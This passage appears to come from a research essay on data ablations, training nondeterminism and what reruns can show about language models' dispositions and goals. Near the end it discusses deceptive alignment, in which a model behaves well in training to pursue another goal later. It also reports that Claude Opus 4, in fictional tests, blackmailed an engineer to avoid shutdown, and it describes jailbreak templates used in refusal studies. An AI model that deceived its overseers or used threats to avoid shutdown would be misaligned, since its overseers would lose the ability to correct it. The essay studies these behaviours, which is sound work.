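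Each of these pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for the researchers to repeat any with a new seed. The error bars come from eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, so they don't include variation between runs. Tice and colleagues point to evidence that language models train much the same way whatever the seed. But the fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues were stable mainly in average accuracy and the timing of learning. Their scores for gender bias, which is closer to the kind of trait at issue here, varied widely.

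If the standard deviation between runs were 5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7, and a gap of 14 points would be suggestive but not conclusive. The 36-point drop from adding documents about well-behaved AIs is far too large for variation of that size to explain. The drop also recurred in models that received the documents at other stages of training. The unfiltered model was built on a checkpoint from O'Brien and colleagues, so an oddity in that one run could affect the baseline in both projects.

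### Exchanging the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares the effect of the choice of post-training data with that of the choice of pretrained model, which neither filtering project did. It studies cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. In anchoring, for example, people who are first asked whether they would allocate more than 74 percent of a budget tend to choose a higher figure than they otherwise would.

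The researchers started from two pretrained models, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion. Each had its own usual instruction data, the sample questions and answers that teach a model to follow requests. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each set separately, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases in the twelve resulting models. The design resembles Travisano's maltose experiment, with pretrained models in place of founding bacteria.

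Each bias has a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the bias usually found in people and a negative score means the opposite. The table covers one form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Each cell lists the scores from the three seeds.

| Pretrained model | Tulu-2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
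| T5 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

All six OLMo models have negative scores and all six T5 models have positive ones, regardless of which data they trained on. This example is favorable because the researchers included this bias after seeing that the two original models differed on it.

Status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was much less stable. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, while the three trained on Flan scored 0.02, 0.03 and −0.02. A researcher with only the first seed would conclude that training on Tulu-2 instead of Flan lowers the score by 0.55, while one with only the third would conclude that it raises the score by 0.29. The average difference is −0.24, with a standard error of about 0.25, so even three seeds aren't enough to establish whether Tulu-2 raises or lowers the score. Testing the models' general ability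 would not have revealed this instability, since all six scored between 45 and 47 percent on a standard knowledge test.

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point in 32-dimensional space. They grouped the points by pretrained model and then by instruction data, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. This score is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap. It was 0.104 when grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Six models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

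The biases therefore followed the pretrained model more than the instruction data. But a silhouette score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlap a great deal, so the result doesn't show where any particular bias came from. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, and each comes from a single pretraining run, so the exchange can show that something about the pretrained model matters, but not whether the pretraining text is responsible. Testing that would require training one architecture on different text, as Tice and colleagues did.

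### Changing the proportions

An ablation can also change how much of something the data contains. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance of opinions in post-training data, using American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

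They trained three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion weights in five ways. All five began with fine-tuning on sample answers. One stopped there, two added either preference training or reinforcement learning, and two added both, in opposite orders. The researchers measured the result as

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that the model favors neither group.

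The models usually exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. When 60 percent of the answers were Democratic, Llama 3.1 scored 0.72 after fine-tuning alone. On questions outside the training data, the models' preferences shifted in the same direction but by less. Reasoning before answering brought the scores closer to the proportions in the data.

The order of training mattered too. In one comparison, Llama's first two training stages used balanced data and only the last used unbalanced data. When preference training came last, after reinforcement learning, a 60 percent share of Democratic answers gave a score of 0.77. When reinforcement learning came last, an 80 percent share gave only 0.74.

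Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on political party with three seeds, changing the order of the data, the starting values of the weights they trained and the sampling in reinforcement learning. The exaggeration appeared with all three seeds. The typical standard deviation of the score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. For Llama after fine-tuning alone it was 0.042, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.72 is nearly three standard deviations. But with a standard deviation of 0.076, two runs could easily differ by 0.1 by chance. Preference training directly after fine-tuning gave the most consistent results for two of the three models, and nearly the most consistent for the third.

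The researchers then tried to remove preferences that Llama had already acquired. Further fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed them, whatever the model's initial preference. Preference training on balanced data left the model close to its earlier preference, and an extreme preference disappeared only if most of the new answers came from the other group. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of data in the last stage could remove it. A developer who searched only the last set of training data for the source of such a preference could therefore find perfectly balanced data.

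A model's earlier training also affected how easily a prompt could override its preference. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard their instructions and give the other group's answer. Among Llama models that favored Democratic answers after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39 percent of questions, compared with 14 percent for those that had favored Democratic answers from the start. Similarly, when Lu and colleagues changed the last text of pretraining, models with equal refusal rates later lost different amounts of refusal.

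### Traits with more than one source

If the repair company removes the customer-service chats and the habit remains, the chats might be irrelevant, or the sample answers in post-training might be enough to produce the habit without the chats. The company can distinguish these possibilities by removing each source separately and then both together. The table gives invented averages over many runs for two kinds of dependence.

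| Training data | If either source is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and sample answers | 90% | 90% |
| Sample answers only | 89% | 4% |
| Chats only | 88% | 5% |
| Neither | 3% | 3% |

In the middle column, removing either source alone changes the habit by only 1 or 2 points, while removing both changes it by 87. Someone who ran only the two separate ablations would probably conclude that neither source matters. In the last column, the separate effects are 86 and 85 points, which add up to almost twice the total effect. An ablation effect therefore doesn't measure a source's share of the credit for a trait.

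If the company does want shares, it can average each source's effect over the two orders of removal. In the middle column, removing the chats first lowers the figure by 1 point, and removing them after the sample answers lowers it by 85, for an average of 43. The same calculation gives 44 for the sample answers, and the two averages now add up to 87. But they don't show that the sources are interchangeable, which the company needs to know if it wants to remove the habit.

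A model can also acquire preferences from training data that doesn't appear to express any. Liu and colleagues used Llama models with opposite preferences to answer ordinary questions, such as math problems, none of which asked for an opinion. Smaller models trained on those answers still shifted towards the preferences of the models that wrote them, their teachers. Pairs of small models with opposite teachers differed by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points on the covered questions, compared with 62.8 points for the teachers. The shift was small, similar in size to the variation between seeds in the main experiment, but its average was in the expected direction for every task, pair of groups and small model. Removing every opinion question from a model's training data would therefore not remove a preference acquired this way.

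A trait may also survive because the filter missed some of the relevant text. For example, a keyword filter will miss a story about a scheming robot if the story contains none of the keywords.

If a trait disappears when part of the training data is removed, that data was necessary in that mixture and order, but perhaps not in others. In the experiments on AI text, filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points in the ordinary mixture, but by only 5 points when the data included documents about well-behaved AIs. Those documents had also left much less misalignment to remove, and filtering eliminated a larger proportion of it, 54 percent compared with 31 percent in the ordinary mixture. On the textbook questions, filtering eliminated a smaller proportion with the documents (a third) than without them (about 45 percent). One run for each mixture isn't enough to tell whether the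 two changes interact.

The evidence on order is somewhat stronger. Tice and colleagues added the well-behaved examples to the filtered data either throughout pretraining or only near the end, when they used about a tenth as many documents. On the article questions, the late additions worked slightly better, with 2 or 3 percent misaligned choices, compared with 4 percent when the examples were added throughout. But in the main models, this advantage did not last through post-training. Models that had seen the examples throughout then chose misaligned actions 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for those that had seen them only at the very end.

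Geneticists face the same problem with gene knockouts, in which they disable a gene and see what changes. They have deleted nearly every gene in baker's yeast, one at a time, and most of the strains still grow in the laboratory. For some of the deleted genes, a duplicate gene or another pathway does the same job. Others matter only in conditions the researchers didn't test. Some pairs of deletions kill the yeast even though each is harmless alone.

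A knockout removes part of an organism that has already evolved, so it tests what the organism needs now. The closest equivalent in AI is disabling part of a finished model, as Rivière and Trott did with attention heads. A data ablation instead changes the history that produced the model. The biological equivalent would be replaying evolution under altered conditions.

### Estimating ablations without retraining

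A company with a million training documents can't train a million models, each missing one document. Data attribution methods try to estimate, from far fewer training runs, how removing each document would change the model. Tice and colleagues propose using these methods to find which pretraining documents affect a model's alignment most.

One method, the influence function, starts from a finished model and calculates how its weights would shift if one example were missing:

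T(without z) − T(with z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇T · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the example and n is the number of examples. ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, H measures how sharply the average loss curves around the final weights, and ∇T is how fast the trait changes as the weights change.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)², and the examples are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets w to their average, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature H is 1. Dividing −3 by the number of examples, 3, gives a predicted change of −1, so the formula predicts that removing this example would lower w to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The error shrinks as the number of examples grows. The formula has other errors for a large neural network, because training rarely ends at a single lowest point and no one can calculate H exactly for billions of weights.

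Another method is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a score for each example, so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts the trait in the model trained on it. Researchers can then estimate the effect of removing a new set of examples by adding up their scores.

Both methods usually add up separate contributions, so they can fail when a trait has two sufficient sources. In the invented example above, an influence function would estimate almost no effect for the chats or the sample answers individually, and would predict that removing both changes the habit by about 3 points instead of 87. The company can use attribution to choose which documents to test, but it still has to remove them and retrain to confirm the effect.

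Because training runs vary by chance, the effect of removing data is usually estimated as an average over runs, Δ(S), but an average can miss important changes. Suppose that with the chats, half of the company's runs produce models that end 90 percent of their answers with a question, and half produce models that do so 10 percent of the time. Without the chats, every run produces a model that does so 50 percent of the time. The average effect is zero, even though the chats make the result of a run much harder to predict. Distributional attribution therefore estimates how removing the data would change the whole spread of outcomes.

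The company may instead want to know why the model it has released behaves as it does. Researchers then estimate what that one run would have produced without the documents, holding fixed the initial weights, the order of the batches and every other random choice. In the table of four seeds, the chats lowered the habit by 20 points for seed 2, even though they raise it by 30 points on average. Both figures are correct, but only the average helps the company predict its next model.

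Estimating a document's effect on a single run also requires a well-defined ablation. If deleting the document moves all the later ones into different batches, the result mixes the effect of the missing text with the effect of a new order. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the document in place and giving it zero weight in the loss. Even then, the estimate will be poor if tiny changes to the data can lead to a quite different model, as Kwok and colleagues' results suggest they can early in training. To check the estimate, researchers have to repeat the run with the ablation and nothing else changed, or they may mistake the effect of a stray rounding difference for an effect of the data.

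## Why the same seed does not reproduce the same model

If the repair company trains its model again with the same code, data and seed, even on the same machine, it may well get a different model. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, but not the order in which the processors add numbers. A different order leads to slightly different rounding, and the differences can grow during training.

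### How the order of addition changes a sum

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a format with a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each addition to fit. The grouping of a sum can therefore change its last digit. In the common 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

AI training uses shorter formats, which round more coarsely. The popular 16-bit format bfloat16 has only eight significant binary digits, so it can store 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Training programs usually keep long running sums in a 32-bit format, which makes these errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

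Each step of training involves a huge number of long sums. The gradient for a single weight adds up contributions from all the tokens in the batch. Most models are trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split a sum among many small units working at once. In some programs, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation known as atomic addition. Tiny differences in timing can then change the order of the additions from one run to the next. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of large language models, this is a common source of variation between runs, mainly in the gradient calculation.

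The order of addition can also change when the software picks a different routine for the same sum. Some programs time several routines on the chip and keep the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues repeated such a search on one chip in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). For one of nine matrix sizes, the second search picked a different routine because the ranking of nearly equal candidates had changed.

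### From the last digit to a different model

A rounding difference in the gradient slightly changes the weights, which changes the next gradient. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how quickly this happens. They started three training runs of a language model with a billion weights, using the same initial weights, seed, code and settings, and compared them by relative distance:

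d = ‖w − w′‖ / ‖w′‖

Here w and w′ are the weights of two runs, treated as vectors, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. After one step, d was 0.0000025, but at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed. By step 100, d was about 0.02, roughly 8,000 times as large. This value was almost the same whether the two runs used one machine or two machines with the same kind of chip. The loss, which the program logged to four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26.

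A full rerun of 69,369 steps with the same seed ended at a distance of 1.34 from the original model, compared with 1.42 for two runs with different seeds. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2, or about 1.41, times that length apart, so we would expect a distance of about 1.42 between unrelated weights. The cosine between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, was 0.11 for the same seed, a faint resemblance, and 0.0004 for different seeds. Yet the rerun predicted held-out text about as well as the original, and after step 10,000 its loss stayed within 0.01 of the average for three runs with different seeds.

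A network with one weight, w, and a loss of (w² − 1)² shows how a tiny difference can decide where training ends. The gradient is 4w(w² − 1), or about −4w when w is close to zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update multiplies a small w by about 1.04. If rounding leaves w at 0.0000001 in one run and −0.0000001 in another, after 500 steps the first will be very close to 1 and the second very close to −1. A real network rarely starts so evenly balanced between two outcomes, but it has far more weights and far more places where a small difference might matter.

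Researchers first noticed this instability in smaller networks. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) asked why different sources of randomness, such as the initial weights and the data order, all caused about the same variation between trained models. They found that an extremely small change to a single weight caused about as much variation as any of those sources, and concluded that anything that changes the weights at all will cause at least this much variation.

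*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* broadly replicated this finding. In short runs, two networks that started out identical except for a slight change to one weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 percent of their predictions. But with only one pass through the data, varying one source of randomness caused 25 to 40 percent less variance than varying all three. The sources became interchangeable only in longer training. In 2022, Zhuang and colleagues studied the randomness introduced by training tools. Chang and colleagues cite that study and Summers and Dinneen's work as evidence that runs diverge even when every seed is fixed.

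### What has to stay the same

Some training programs repeat exactly on one setup but give a different result if the setup changes. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained a model with eight billion weights on two GPUs and got bitwise identical results when they repeated the run. When they divided the same model among four GPUs, the results changed, because each GPU added up a different part of each sum. Before any training, the switch to four GPUs changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in a 4-bit number format as in bfloat16.

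Changing the type of chip causes further differences. Cooper and colleagues ran the same seven matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, using NVIDIA's standard library and 32-bit numbers. No multiplication gave identical results on all three. When two chips gave different results, 88 to 99 percent of the numbers in the output differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the size of a typical output value.

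Donaghy and colleagues describe several other differences between chips. Some chips round once when calculating a × b + c, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also generate three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed.

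A software setting labeled "deterministic" does not always make results repeatable. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), repeating a calculation with a trained language model gave identical results at only 30 percent of positions in the text, and PyTorch's deterministic mode did not fix this. The cause was a routine in one of NVIDIA's libraries, and switching it off made the results match at every position.

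That example concerns inference, the use of a finished model, where rounding changes the output but not the weights. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that the predictions of a model running on a single GPU depended slightly on which other requests the GPU was processing at the same time. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted the most. If two tokens are nearly tied, such a shift can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Asking one model the same question many times measures this variation, but not the variation between training runs.

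The two kinds of variation occur together in reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the answers and another calculates the updates. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports large gaps between the probabilities that the two programs calculate for the same model. The second program then calculates the update as if a slightly different model had written the answers.

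An unnoticed change in the input can look like a rounding effect. One of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested has a standard prompt that includes the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the share of prompts with different answers on different chips rose by as much as 37.6 percentage points. The team fixed the date for all the experiments it reported.

### Which harmful requests 150 models refuse

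Chang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that refuses the same harmful requests. They used DataDecide, a public collection of models with a billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. The models come from 25 data recipes, which differ in where the text came from and how developers filtered and mixed it, with three pretraining seeds for each recipe. The researchers made two post-trained versions of each of these 75 models, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models.

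The researchers collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful requests, all worded to get past a model's safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each response was a refusal. The researchers then calculated the share of each model's responses to each request that were not refusals, and how closely these shares correlated between pairs of models.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each share, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with

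r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

where r is the observed correlation and ρ_a and ρ_b measure how well each model's results agree with a repeat of the same test. If r were 0.80 and both models had a reliability of 0.96, the corrected correlation would be 0.83. The table shows the corrected averages.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
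| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Replacing the safety data for one recipe left the gap between shared and separate runs nearly the same.

Even the lowest correlation is high, partly because some requests are easier than others for almost any model to refuse. When the researchers subtracted the average effects of each request's content and wording on a subset of 1,212 requests, the correlation gap between shared and separate pretraining runs rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

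The pattern of refusals was distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For every run, the researchers used the refusals of one post-trained model to search for the run's other post-trained model among candidates from all 75 runs. They found it every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly selected requests. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar pretraining run was much harder, and they succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts.

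The recipe explained 49 percent of the variance between models in how often they failed to refuse overall, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run within a recipe and 19 percent for post-training. These shares are uncertain, and the 95 percent interval for the recipe runs from 12 to 70 percent. Still, a developer that retrains on the same data can predict the new model's overall rate better than it can predict which requests the model will refuse.

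A single model per recipe gives a poor estimate even of the overall rate. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. The standard error of a single model was 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation between recipes. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by √3.

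The AI judge missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8 percent, but the researchers lowered this to 27.8 percent after checking a sample of its labels. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar answers, it could have exaggerated the agreement between models from one pretraining run. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 responses from four models themselves. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the judge's labels on the same responses. The 95 percent interval for their figure was 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real but its size is less certain. All the models also come from one family and have at most a billion weights.

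### Repeating a pretraining run with its own seed

Models from the same pretraining run also share a seed, so these results alone could not show whether the shared run or the shared seed made them agree. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated one of the DataDecide runs twice with its original seed and confirmed that the initial weights matched the original bit for bit. Each rerun took about 745 GPU hours, compared with about 30 for post-training a model, which helps explain why few researchers have tried this.

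The original model and the two reruns form three pairs, whose post-trained models correlated at 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851, for an average of 0.844. On the same data recipe, models from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models from a single pretraining run at 0.985. The share of the gap that the seed recovered is

(0.844 − 0.814) / (0.985 − 0.814) = 0.030 / 0.171 ≈ 0.18

The reported figure is 17.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 12.6 to 22.5 percent. The other 82 percent or so depends on something during the run that the seed did not fix.

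The true effect of the seed could be even smaller, because the interval accounts for the choice of requests but not for the choice of pretraining runs. Correlations between pairs of the three runs with different seeds ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. The first rerun's correlations with the two original models from other seeds were 0.827 and 0.829, close to its correlation of 0.839 with the model from its own seed. On harmless requests, the first rerun agreed less with the model from its own seed (0.793) than models from different seeds agreed with each other (0.851). With so few runs, we can't be sure that sharing a seed made the models' refusals more alike at all.

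The two reruns shared a setup, while the original run used different hardware and software, which might have lowered its agreement with them. But the reruns agreed with each other only about 0.01 more than the first rerun agreed with the original, and the interval for this difference includes zero.

Chang and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the initial weights and the data order, both of which the seed controls. They trained two more models, each with the initial weights of one original run and the data order of another. After post-training, models that shared only the initial weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only the data order. Models that shared neither correlated at 0.823. The researchers estimated the effect of sharing each at −0.001, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.006.

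The initial weights and the data order could still matter despite the results of these partial reruns. If any small difference can make training produce a different model, fixing one source of variation won't reproduce the model while others remain. Similarly, removing the customer-service chats has little effect when the sample answers can produce the habit alone. To test the initial weights or the data order separately, researchers would have to eliminate the rounding differences too.

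Rounding mattered much less after pretraining. In short tests, post-training runs with the same starting model and seed had different losses from the third step on. But two models from one pretraining run refused almost exactly the same requests, even though the rounding and the order of the post-training examples differed. This fits the earlier evidence that pretrained networks are often less sensitive to tiny changes.

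### What deterministic training requires

Developers can eliminate these differences by controlling every step that affects rounding. In *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) recorded the software's random choices in one run and replayed them in the next. They also replaced operations that gave varying results on the hardware. This let them reproduce the evaluation results of seven models exactly.

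For a large language model, the developer also has to fix the order in which many GPUs combine their results. DeepSeek's engineers did this for the models in *DeepSeek-V4*. In one part of the gradient calculation, they replaced atomic addition by giving each processing unit its own storage area and then adding up those areas in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the loss of speed as minimal.

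A fixed order can be slow because some units have to wait their turn. *DASH* (2026) describes a schedule that makes the deterministic gradient calculation for attention up to 1.28 times as fast, and says deterministic training is increasingly standard practice in industry. One reason is debugging. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues point out in *OpGuard* that a software bug or faulty chip can corrupt a run long before anyone notices, and that comparing the losses of two runs does little to show where the problem began. If healthy runs match bit for bit, engineers can look for the first calculation that differs.

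Making reinforcement learning repeat exactly still takes some care. According to vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility*, the user has to remove one attention library, select another, turn on deterministic settings in two programs and set a fixed method for communication between GPUs.

Getting the same result on different hardware is harder. Donaghy and colleagues wrote their own mathematical operations, which add numbers in the same order on every type of chip and apply the same rules for rounding and very small numbers. They also calculated each random number directly from the seed and a position, so it does not depend on how the work is divided among chips.

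Rhyner and colleagues avoid having to fix the order of addition. A 32-bit floating-point number can exactly store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If all the numbers in a sum are multiples of a common unit, and their absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ of those units, no rounding occurs and any order gives the same answer. Numbers in the 4-bit format have so few digits that 99.2 percent of the matrix results in one experiment met this condition. The program quickly checks the condition and uses a slower, exact method where the check fails. For some parts of training, including attention, it always uses exact methods.

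The table compares reported running times with those of ordinary training. The figure for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, comes from a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues.

| System | What can change without changing the result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing | 1.02 times |
| CertiSum | Number of GPUs, maker of the GPUs | 1.12 to 1.77 times |
| OPEN-1B | Number of devices, type of processor | 5.2 to 6.8 times |

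The baselines differ, so these figures are only a rough guide. Rhyner and colleagues compare their system with a version that does not guarantee exact sums, while Donaghy and colleagues compare theirs with well-optimized standard software. The evidence also differs in scope. Rhyner and colleagues showed bitwise identical training on AMD and NVIDIA chips for only 200 steps. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model on 400 billion tokens but, as Rhyner and colleagues note, did not report replaying the training on a different number of devices.

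Donaghy and colleagues built their system so that outsiders could check that a model came from the published data and code. Training the model took about 28 days on 48 GPUs. At the speed they measured for eight GPUs, replaying the whole run would take about 110 days, and they consider a full replay on one machine infeasible. They propose instead that many volunteers each repeat a few steps and compare the results with the published record.

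The work can be divided like this only because the original run already exists. Each volunteer can start from a saved checkpoint without waiting for anyone else. To find out what would have happened without the customer-service chats, the repair company has to train through all the remaining steps in sequence, because no later checkpoints of that altered run exist.

### Replaying one run and sampling many

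Suppose the repair company's original training was not deterministic. The trait T of the finished model then depends on the rounding at every step, ε, as well as on the data D and the seeded choices r. The effect of the chats, S, on that one run is

δ(S) = T(D, r₀, ε₀) − T(D without S, r₀, ε₀)

where r₀ and ε₀ are the values from the original run. The company knows r₀ because it kept the seed, but it has no record of the order of every addition, so it can't reproduce ε₀. It can calculate the first term by testing the model it has, but not the second.

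Suppose the original model ends 90 percent of its answers with a question, and a model retrained with the same seed but without the chats does so 40 percent of the time. The company then repeats the original training four times with nothing changed and gets 85, 45, 70 and 40 percent. Because one of these runs also gave 40 percent with the chats included, the company can't tell whether the chats or the rounding caused the 50-point difference in its first comparison.

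It can still estimate the average effect of the chats, because that requires only enough runs with and without them. Rounding is one more source of chance, like the order of the data, and averaging over many runs reduces its influence. The same is true of p, the probability that a trait appears in a replay. If the trait appears in 30 of 100 independent runs, the estimate is 30 percent, even if no one can repeat any of those runs exactly.

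Rounding can affect whether training works. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) describes experiments on small language models in which stable reruns with the same configuration and seed ended with losses up to about 0.02 apart. In a less stable setup, rounding could determine whether training stalled. Researchers can't replay a stalled run to find out why it failed unless the training was deterministic, but they can easily count how often such runs stall.

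The hardware still has to suit the question. If one chip or number format makes a trait more likely, runs that use it will give a biased estimate of how often the trait appears in training with other setups. The company should also give each run a new seed, because runs that share a seed can only measure how often the trait appears with that seed.

Deterministic training doesn't remove the need for many runs, but repeating the same run 100 times gives 100 copies of one model. Determinists raise the same objection to Gould's replay: restarting life from identical conditions would produce the same history.

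Exact replay lets the company calculate δ(S), but the result can be easy to misread. If the habit disappears when the company removes a single document, removing almost any other document early in training might have had the same effect. To find out whether the document's content mattered, the company would have to remove many other documents, one at a time, and compare the results.

Some claims about a single run can be tested without replaying it exactly. Training several copies from a saved checkpoint can show how likely the model already was to develop a habit at that point, even if rounding varies between the copies. But if only half of the copies develop the habit, they can't show what settled the outcome in the original run.

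The company can fork only from checkpoints that it saved. Truong recreated missing checkpoints of a tiny network from its seed, but the company can't do that with ordinary nondeterministic training. Retraining from the same seed would produce a different run, and its checkpoints might not capture the moment when the original model acquired its habit.

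## What reruns can show about an AI system's goals

Suppose the repair company's post-training included reinforcement learning, and the scoring program gave extra points to answers that led the user to write back. The model ends most of its answers with a question, and an engineer concludes that its goal is to keep people talking. Such a goal would be more worrying than a habit of asking questions, because a model that had it might also leave out a step of the repair so that the user has to ask again.

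### From a rewarded habit to a goal

A goal in this sense is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about, including in situations it never met in training. The engineer's argument has three steps:

1. The model has a certain disposition.
2. It has this disposition because training rewarded certain behavior.
3. The model therefore has the goal that the reward favored.

The company can check the first step by testing the model. It can also train more models to see whether the disposition is typical of its training recipe, which it may not be. Chang and colleagues compared 91 templates for disguising a harmful request and found the one that most often got past each model's safeguards. The best template was the same for 67 percent of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but for only 27 percent of pairs from different runs on the same data.

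To test the second step, the company can fork the model just before reinforcement learning and train some copies with the extra points and others without. If only the copies trained with the extra points develop the habit, the points caused it, at least in this recipe. If both groups develop it, the points may be irrelevant, or they may be one of several causes, each sufficient on its own.

Neither kind of replay can test the third step, because several goals can produce the same behavior. The model may ask questions to prolong the conversation, to find out whether the repair worked, or to earn a high score. It may also have no goal and have only learned how answers usually end. If all four kinds of model behave alike during training, they receive the same rewards.

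Let G₁ and G₂ be rival claims about which goal the recipe produces, and let B be the habit. After n independent runs that all show the habit, the odds between the two claims are

P(G₁ | data) / P(G₂ | data) = [P(G₁) / P(G₂)] × [P(B | G₁) / P(B | G₂)]ⁿ

If each goal would always lead to the habit, the last ratio is 1. Raising it to the power of 100 still gives 1, so a hundred reruns would not change the odds.

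Evolutionary explanations of motives have the same gap. Even if a liking for sweet food evolved in every replay, this would not show that people have reproduction as a goal, since someone eating honey is not usually trying to have descendants.

Reruns become informative about goals once researchers find a situation in which the rival goals lead to different actions. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of an AI agent that learned to play a video game. Its training rewarded it for reaching a gold coin, but the coin was always at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. A researcher could train 100 such agents, move the coin so that reaching it no longer means going right, and count how many pursue it.

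Such tests are harder to design for language models. OpenAI describes one on its alignment blog. Suppose researchers train a model on documents claiming that the program that grades its code prefers a certain style, and the model starts to write in that style. It may be trying to satisfy the grader. But it may also have inferred that users prefer the style, or the documents may just have made the style come up more readily. The researchers therefore set the grader's supposed preference against that of another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, so the model has to choose between them.

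A test can also miss a disposition that appears only in certain circumstances. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt resembled the insecure-code training data, its rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41 percent.

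The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Hubinger points out that nobody can distinguish such a model from a well-intentioned one by its behavior during training. If it also recognizes the tests, rerunning its training will only produce more models that pass them. Hubinger proposes developing better tools for examining what happens inside a model.

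### How Anthropic traced blackmail in Claude

Developers have begun to publish investigations of where unwanted dispositions came from. In 2025, Anthropic described fictional scenarios in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. This behavior does not by itself show that training had rewarded self-preservation or that Claude had acquired survival as a goal.

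*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same research, considers three explanations. Claude's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. Other training, such as training to improve its abilities, might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave.

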